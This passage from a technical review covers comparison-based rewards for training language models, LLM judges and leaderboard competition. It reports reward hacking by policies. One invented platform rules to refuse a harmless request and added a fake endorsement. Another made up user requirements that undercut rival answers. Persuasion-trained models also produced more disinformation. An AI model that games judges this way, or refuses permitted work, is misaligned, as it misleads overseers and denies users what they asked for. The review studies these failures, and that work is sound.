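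These results suggest that near ties should often count for less, whereas Choi and colleagues want them to count fully. But both methods beat GRPO, possibly for different reasons. Dropping the division reduces training on groups with nearly equal scores, and ranking limits the influence of outliers within a group. Choi and colleagues compared GOPO only with standard GRPO, so their results don't show which change is better.

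For images, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tested the removal of the division directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text legibly and measured the pictures with scores that played no part in training. The last row also adds a small KL penalty, which the other runs lacked:

| | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
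| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without the division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Dropping the division recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score but only 13% of the loss on HPSv3, a model of human preferences, and it barely reduced text accuracy. The KL penalty recovered more of what was lost but reduced text accuracy more. So the division seems to cause some of the harm, but probably not most of it.

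This is a limited test of Wang and colleagues' diagnosis. The reward measured only whether the text was legible, so training could ruin the rest of the image even with perfectly scaled advantages. He and colleagues still prefer dropping the division over using Pref-GRPO, because dropping it needs no comparisons and works with any reward.

Dropping the division isn't always safe, though. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with separate rewards for making the right call and for using the right format. Models trained with standard GRPO used the correct format 76% of the time. Those trained without the division never learned the format, and their accuracy was slightly lower.

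Other remedies deal with the near ties directly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests leaving out prompts whose images all score about the same, or using a reward model that distinguishes images better. A developer could also keep win rates but count close scores as a draw, worth half a win to each side. If differences below 0.05 counted as draws, all four outputs in the nearly tied group would have a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. In the other group, the leader would get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58 each, which is almost what GRPO gives them. But choosing the threshold requires an estimate of the noise, just as the employer in Lazear and Rosen's model needs one to set the right prize gap.

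### Why the reward curve stays flat

Developers usually follow training by plotting the average reward. With win rates inside a group, this plot can't show anything. A group of G images has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each comparison produces one win. The average image therefore wins (G − 1)/2 of its G − 1 comparisons, so the mean win rate is always

((G − 1) / 2) / (G − 1) = 1/2

Suppose four images have true qualities of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a perfect judge compares every pair. Their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. These rates stay the same if training improves the images to 7, 8, 9 and 10 or worsens them to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average win rate is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if some comparisons are draws that count as half a win.

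The policy can still learn, because images that win more than half of their comparisons become more likely. But this learning comes entirely from the contest. Gao and colleagues' Team-GRPO credits each sample with what it adds to the group's total reward, and here the total is always G/2. Removing one image leaves (G − 1)/2, so its advantage would be

G/2 − G/(G − 1) × (G − 1)/2 = 0

Every image would get an advantage of zero, and training would stop. A correction that helps with diversity bonuses would therefore be useless for Pref-GRPO, where the developer wants the samples to compete.

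GOPO avoids the flat curve because its reward model still scores every answer, so Choi and colleagues can plot the average. But average scores can rise without the outputs improving, as UnifiedReward's did while the images turned dark. A developer using Pref-GRPO could track progress by having the judge compare new images with a fixed set from the untrained model. That win rate can move above or below one half, but it becomes less informative once the trained model wins nearly every comparison, and it would reflect any bias in the judge.

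## Language models as tournament judges, and how they are gamed

For tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as planning a trip or writing a research report, the judge is usually another language model. It reads the question, two or more answers and often a rubric (a list of what a good answer should do), then picks a winner.

Language models seem to judge better when they can compare candidates. *GRRM* had Gemini 2.5 Pro either score translations one at a time or rank a whole group in a single call. Gemini put 56% of pairs in the right order when scoring and 70% when ranking. On passages full of idioms and slang, the figures were 51% and 89%. Ties probably explain some of this gap, since separate scoring often gave several translations the same top mark, and a tie counted as an error if one translation was better.

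### Turning verdicts into rewards

The most thorough method compares every pair and rewards each answer with its win rate, as Pref-GRPO does for images. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each comparison changes an answer's rating by

step size × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability of winning, given the current ratings. A win over a strong answer therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. When every answer is compared with every other, all of them have nearly the same opponents, so Elo adds little information beyond the win rate. Elo is more useful when the developer skips some pairs to save computation.

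*Reward Reasoning Model* uses a knockout to pick the best of 32 answers, which takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair. But training also requires ranking the losers, which a knockout does poorly. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a random draw of eight answers puts the two best in the same half three times out of seven, and the second best is then eliminated before the final.

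Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduce this problem by seeding the draw. The model writes one reference answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and the judge compares the seven other answers with it. The program then pairs the strongest answer with the weakest, the second strongest with the second weakest, and so on. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips, using this format and four others. The last column shows how often its plans beat those of a strong commercial model:

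| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Comparison with the reference answer only | 7 | 27.8% |

The win rate before this training was 16.4%, so every format helped. Seeding needed half as many comparisons as judging every pair and achieved nearly all of the same improvement. In a separate comparison, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separately scored answers stayed at 16.4%. This gap overstates the value of the tournament because ArenaRL's judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge read only the final answers.

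### Tournament-GRPO

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated a random knockout several times instead of seeding it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer research questions using a search engine and a web browser. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question in advance, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge.

For each question, the model writes eight answers and the program shuffles them into four pairs. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and each winner gets one point and enters the next round. After 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls, the champion has three points, the runner-up has two, the losing semi-finalists have one each and the other four have none. The program then shuffles all eight answers again and holds another tournament. After three tournaments, or 21 calls, it adds up each answer's points, s, and rescales them:

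reward = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

An answer in the required format gets an additional reward of 1, and GRPO turns the totals into advantages. If all eight answers have the right format, the rescaling has almost no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The rescaling only changes the weight of the contest relative to the format.

Knockouts also distribute the training pressure differently from all pairs. The table shows what each answer would get, averaged over many random draws with a perfect judge:

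| True rank | Points per tournament | Advantage from knockouts | Advantage from all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | +2.32 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 1.43 | +0.61 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 1.00 | +0.14 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.69 | −0.21 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.53 |

Like a top-heavy prize scheme, knockouts push hard towards the best answer and make little distinction among the worst.

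Yang and colleagues tested the models on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. These are the results after one pass through the training data:

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 |
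| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 |

Ranking with three tournaments scored 6.03 points higher than comparing all pairs and used a quarter fewer judge calls. Adding a fourth tournament removed almost all of that lead, even though more comparisons should make the ranking more reliable. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences are probably chance. They tried ten tournament settings, including groups of four from which the judge picked two winners. Scores ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 and averaged 47.15, only 0.9 points above comparing all pairs.

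Scoring each point of the rubric separately also catches up with comparing all pairs when training runs longer. After a second pass through the data, GDPO, which uses separate scoring, reached 50.71, just ahead of all pairs at 50.57. The ten tournament settings averaged 51.81, and the best reached 55.09.

The judge that supplied the rewards also graded these tests, so the models could have learned its preferences. To check this, Yang and colleagues had another Qwen model grade models from the first pass. The tournament models came from the version in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. They scored between 38.64 and 43.06 with one to four tournaments, while the best other method, all pairs, scored 35.50. The advantage of tournaments therefore isn't specific to one judge, but it's unclear how many tournaments a developer should run.

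### Comparing the reasoning

Tournaments can also help when a program can check the answer. If all eight solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from them, and DAPO discards the group. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends these groups to a judge that compares the reasoning, and keeps the right-or-wrong rewards for the other groups.

The judge compares each new solution with the best, middle and worst of those already finished. The second solution has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group of eight needs 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. A solution that happened to face strong opponents would have an unfairly low win rate, so the program fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results and uses those as rewards.

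Zhou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Ministral model this way, and 43% of groups went to the judge. With no groups thrown away, the model had to write only 455 solutions per update instead of 908. It averaged 53.9 on six tests of mathematics, science and programming, compared with 46.3 when trained on right-or-wrong rewards alone.

Most of that gain doesn't require a tournament. When the judge scored the solutions in these groups one at a time, the average was 51.3. So about two thirds of the improvement came from using groups that would otherwise have been wasted, and the remaining third from comparing the solutions. Using comparisons for every group, including those the program could already separate, gave 51.6. The main judge had 685 billion parameters, so the small model was learning from the judgments of a much larger one.

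When every solution is wrong, the most convincing one may get the highest reward. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge ranked structured attempts, such as finding a pattern in small cases, above unsupported guesses. That ranking is sensible, but it could also teach a model to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. It did no obvious harm in these runs, because the final tests counted right answers instead of using the judge's rankings.

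### Position, length and style

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears, as the image judge in *Think Before You Score* often did. A policy can't learn to exploit this if the program randomises the order, so the bias mostly adds noise. But the policy can learn to exploit a judge's biases about length, formatting and wording, because it controls all three.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of answer length on scores in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. The benchmark reports an ordinary win rate and one that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. In one comparison, two small reward models were used with the same training method, and one led to answers 20% longer than the other. The longer answers had the higher ordinary win rate (48.3%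 against 44.2%) but the lower corrected one (37.7% against 42.2%), so a developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would have chosen the wrong reward model.

The effect of formatting or a confident tone alone is harder to measure. Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark, has an option called style control that adjusts for length and formatting together. For one model discussed below, turning it on lowered the win rate from over 95% to 86% on difficult prompts and 91% on creative writing. That model also repeatedly praised its own answers, which style control doesn't correct for.

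### Text aimed at the judge

In 2024, researchers showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks. Developers have since written judging instructions that warn against such tricks, and they train some models to ignore instructions hidden in their input. But people designed the 2024 answer by hand, whereas a policy can find its own tricks during training and adapt them to each prompt.

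This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. That model labelled the data for training smaller Qwen judges, the smaller judges rewarded the policies, and gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies' answers.

Policies trained against judges that scored answers without first reasoning showed ordinary reward hacking. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. The largest judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (88 on a scale where 100 is perfect), so tests on such answers poorly predict how reliable a judge will remain when a policy trains against it.

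When the judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, but the researchers found that a Llama policy with eight billion parameters was gaming the judges. It used the same strategy consistently across the 100 or so examples they read. Asked for 350 words on habits that make a person successful, for instance, it refused, claimed that the platform's rules forbade the request, made up a rule to match, and added what looked like an independent note approving the refusal.

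The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3.

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on its win rate against the other answers in its group. It won 90.8% of its comparisons on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. One of its tricks was to invent user requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, the judge, tended to treat these as real, which counted against the other answer. This is closer to sabotage than anything in the arithmetic of DPO or GRPO, because the judge rates the rival answer lower even though that answer hasn't changed, just as students undercounted the envelopes of their productive colleagues.

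The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without it, the policies trained against those judges fooled them but not gpt-oss-120b. A policy may therefore learn more about a judge's weaknesses by training against a closer copy of it.

### When preferences go in circles

Comparisons can cause trouble even if nothing is gaming the judge. Suppose a judge ranks three answers on three qualities and prefers whichever answer is better on two of them:

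| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on most criteria can rank three answers in a circle. Answer A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce these results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same score and predicts that each answer has an even chance in every match, although the judge always picks the same winner for each pair. In a knockout tournament, the answer that sits out the first match wins, because it beats the winner of that match.

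Nash learning from human feedback can handle such cycles by looking for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Suppose a policy gives A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A rival that always gives C beats it 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. If the policy gives each answer a third of the time, no rival can win more than half. This result is sensible when all three answers are good, but the method doesn't protect against a judge that can be fooled, because a policy that tricked the judge into preferring it every time would also meet the definition.

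Umer and colleagues use a model that can represent cycles. It places each answer as a point on several planes. If two points are equally far from the centre, the preference between them on that plane is proportional to

sin(angle of the first answer − angle of the second answer)

If A is 120 degrees ahead of B, B is 120 degrees ahead of C and C is 120 degrees ahead of A, each difference has a sine of 0.87. Each answer therefore beats the next by the same amount, as in rock, paper, scissors.

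The GPRL training method uses three planes. On each plane, it averages an answer's results against the rest of its group and divides by the standard deviation. It then combines the planes in a weighted sum. GPRL also tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each plane. If one plane starts to dominate, GPRL reduces that plane's weight and raises the KL penalty.

Starting from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, GPRL reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. With only one plane, it reached 44.2%. One plane can represent a cycle, so most of the gain must come from something other than representing cycles. The averaging also removes cycles within a group. In a group with one copy each of A, B and C, every answer's wins and losses cancel, so all three get an advantage of zero.

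GPRL's main benefit seems to be that no single quality, such as length, can dominate the reward. Its answers were the shortest of any method that used a reward model. When Umer and colleagues standardised all the planes together instead of separately, the answers became about 30% longer and the corrected win rate fell by roughly 4 points. The program that adjusts the weights added 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five. GPRL still only limits exploitation, because with equal weights, an answer that gains 1 on one plane and loses 0.4 on each of the other two comes out ahead.

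### How well the defences work

Swapping the order of answers deals with position bias fairly well. Zhang and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and add up the scores, which doubles the number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues choose one order at random, which requires no extra comparisons but leaves more noise. If a judge always picked whichever answer came first, the first method would score every pair as a tie, while the second would choose winners at random.

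Repeating the same judgment and taking a majority vote also reduces noise. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, voting over 16 judgments raised the smaller model's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% on a standard test. Voting can't remove a bias that affects every judgment.

Judges from different model families, which Zhang and colleagues use in their evaluation, might catch more of these biases. They would not necessarily have caught the Llama policy, whose invented rules fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

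Rubrics can improve a judge's decisions, but they don't stop policies from gaming the judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised an untrained judge's agreement with that model from 42 to 61. They raised a trained judge's agreement only from 88 to 90, and policies trained with that judge still earned high rewards for answers that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either.

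Developers can track a model's progress by comparing its answers with a fixed reference, but not from win rates within a group. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their policy's answers with GPT-4o's, but its measured performance rose while it was learning to deceive the judge. They discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

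## Competing for votes: simulated audiences and public leaderboards

A judge model stands in for the people a company wants to win over, such as customers, voters or readers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on the choices of simulated audiences and found that the models won more often but also misled people more. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, real people vote, and much of the effort to win comes from the companies, which decide what to train on and which model to enter.

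### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou used two models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, speeches for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The model wrote two messages about each training item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters based on short biographies, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character wrote down its thoughts and chose a message. The majority decided the winner, so a vote of 11 to 9 counted as much as a unanimous one.

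El and Zou trained the model on these results in two ways, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate only the winning message and the reasoning that preceded it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the characters thought of both messages.

The win rates below come from comparisons with the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged:

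| | Qwen, untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama, untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
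| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| **Social media:** win rate | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Most of the harms rose along with the win rates. However, Qwen's misrepresentation rate went up even though it hardly gained any sales, and Llama's disinformation rate fell even though it won more votes on social media.

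The paper's summary makes the relationship look simpler than it is by pairing a 4.9-point gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The 4.9-point gain came from a Llama model, while the increases came from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points.

The gain in sales seems to carry over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its win rate with the simulated customers. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, but many people judged the same few pitches, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

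### What counted as harm

GPT-4o checked each message by answering a yes-or-no question about it. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. One post about a bombing counted as disinformation because it gave a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78. The question didn't cover false claims without numbers.

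The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou accept that populism can express real public feeling, but they treat it as a fault when a model adopts it only because it wins votes. The misrepresentation question was whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive business practices, which isn't quite the same as whether the pitch itself was misleading.

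El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by labelling 20 messages by hand for each of the five tests. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 messages for four tests and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

Many of the increases involve very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise in Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers, from about 17 to 49 under text feedback.

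El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a different audience, giving GPT-4o-mini only each character's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The audience can't affect a model that hasn't been trained yet, so comparing the untrained Llama's results across the two experiments gives a useful check on the noise. Its disinformation rate on social media was 7.8% in the main experiment and 5.9% in the repeat, a larger difference than most of the changes in the table.

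The win rates rose in the repeat too, mostly by more than before, but the harms were less consistent:

| Average change in the share of flagged messages | Characters with biographies | Characters with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in elections | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
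| Encouraging unsafe acts | +22% | −6% |

Populist language increased in all eight training runs, which makes it the most reliable result. The effect on disinformation seems to depend on the model and on who is choosing. El and Zou draw a similar conclusion and suggest that some persuasive tricks may work only on characters with a life story and a worldview.

### Competition or approval?

The models had instructions to stay true to the product description in the sales task, and to the candidate's biography or the facts in the other tasks. The prompts for those other tasks also called for a speech as compelling as possible or a post that would get the most likes. Training rewarded only the messages' appeal, because the audience chose between messages without checking them against the source.

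In one example, neither the product description for a watch case nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model claimed "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. A customer who can't check the material has no reason to rate the pitch lower for inventing it. El and Zou note that real users might know more than the simulated ones and penalize such inventions, which could reduce the harm.

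El and Zou's experiments can't separate the effects of competition from those of ordinary training for approval, although they blame competition for the harms. The two messages in each pair came from the same model and promoted the same product or candidate, even though the simulated voters were told they were choosing between two candidates. With no rival involved, the comparison only determined which message to imitate, much as a comparison in RLHF determines which answer a reward model should score higher.

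El and Zou did not run two useful controls. The first would have the same characters rate each message separately, then train the model to imitate the message with the higher average rating. If the model's misrepresentation rose just as much, approval would be enough to explain the increase. The second would train the model on a randomly chosen message from each pair, to see how much the extra training alone changes its writing.

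This setup also leaves little room for sabotage. A message can't refer to the message it competes with, and rejection fine-tuning doesn't push the model away from the losing message. When the trained Llama or Qwen attacked a candidate's opponents, as in a speech about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", those opponents were outside the comparison.

Companies can already run this kind of training fairly easily. El and Zou tried it on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election data but accepted the data for sales and social media. One of their own training runs takes an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

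### How companies compete on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says that investors now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, so companies have good reason to care about them.

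Voting doesn't change a model's parameters. A company has to act on the results, for example by releasing the variant that did best or training the next model on the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied both practices using records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and they say this experience led to the study.

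"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. It found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. None of the private models it found came from an academic lab. A developer could see the scores of its private variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the site gave a few companies preferential treatment. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts could be largely true, because a rule that applies to everyone still favours companies that know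 about it and can afford to produce dozens of variants.

### The best of several equal models

Testing many variants can raise a company's published score even if they are all equally good. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a model plays n matches against opponents of about its own strength, and there are no ties, chance gives its measured score a standard error of about

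347 / √n

The standard error of a model's score is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Suppose a company submits ten copies of a model whose true score is 1200 and publishes only the highest score. By chance, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so after 1,000 votes per copy the company can expect to publish a score of about 1217.

The table shows how many points selection adds in such cases. In the last column, each variant gets 1,000 votes, the company releases the best, and that model then gets 2,000 fresh votes, which count together with the old ones:

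| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 1,000 votes each, then 2,000 fresh ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

New votes reduce the advantage because the winning variant's luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them. If the site discarded all the old votes, the advantage would disappear.

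Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from noise.

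The size of the benefit is more open to dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty variants in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and put the real effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the 14 points in the table. Arena's estimate is therefore much more realistic than the simulated gains when the variants are equal.

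Real variants differ in quality, though. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of ten after 1,000 votes will appear, on average, 35 points better than a typical variant. About 27 of those points are a real difference, and 8 are luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

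Arena sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit of testing. This is reasonable if voters prefer the winning variant because it's more useful. But testing will also select a variant that only has a more appealing style, and it favors companies that test many variants over those that test one.

### Who gets the data

Every vote also gives the developers of the two competing models a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of the contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

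Arena countered that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Developers also collect data through private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some of these prompts help a developer prepare for later contests, because users often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts they examined appeared again word for word in January.

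To estimate what the data is worth, they trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
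| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. It could also mean that practice with real users' questions makes a model better at answering them, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard. Rankings on the two have agreed very closely in the past, but they might not for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

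This experiment is evidence about what training does to a model, not about whether OpenAI, Google or any other company trained on its Arena data. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies did, given how much a high ranking is worth, but they could observe only how many models a company entered and how often those models appeared. They also had no access to the private variants' scores, so they couldn't calculate how much any company gained by choosing among those variants.

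### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The announcement by Meta's head of generative AI, reproduced in Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison realised only after first reporting the ranking that this version wasn't the model people could download.

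LMArena responded in a statement on 8 April (also reproduced in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules wasn't what the site expected from developers. LMArena added the public version of Maverick to the site, promised to change its rules and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

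Meta had labelled the model "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of variants and had optimised this one for chat. So the operators' complaint was about how clearly Meta had disclosed that the model was customised.

By 11 April the public version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025), which relays a report by TechCrunch. The fall in rank shows that voters liked the public version much less than the experimental one, but not how much of the difference came from style, or whether tuning for chat made the experimental version less accurate. The episode does establish that Meta entered one model, released another, and advertised the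 first one's score when it announced the second.

### Style control

The site's operators had been trying to separate style from substance since before this episode. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which Arena-Hard also offers. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β is the score of each model, z lists the differences in style and γ is the weight that voters seem to give to each of them. The list covers length in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative to the total, so for length it is

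(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The program then normalises the differences and estimates β and γ together from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, γ captures the effect and the models no longer get credit for it.

Length mattered by far the most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would beat an equally good one 56% of the time, while an answer with one extra unit of bold text would win only 50.5% of the time.

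Some models' ranks changed a lot:

| | All prompts: before | After | Hard prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models fell behind most of the larger ones, which suggests that much of their earlier position came from presentation. ChatGPT's main model ranked first on both lists.

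Style control can also overcorrect. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and the formula may attribute some of that improvement to style. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style properly.

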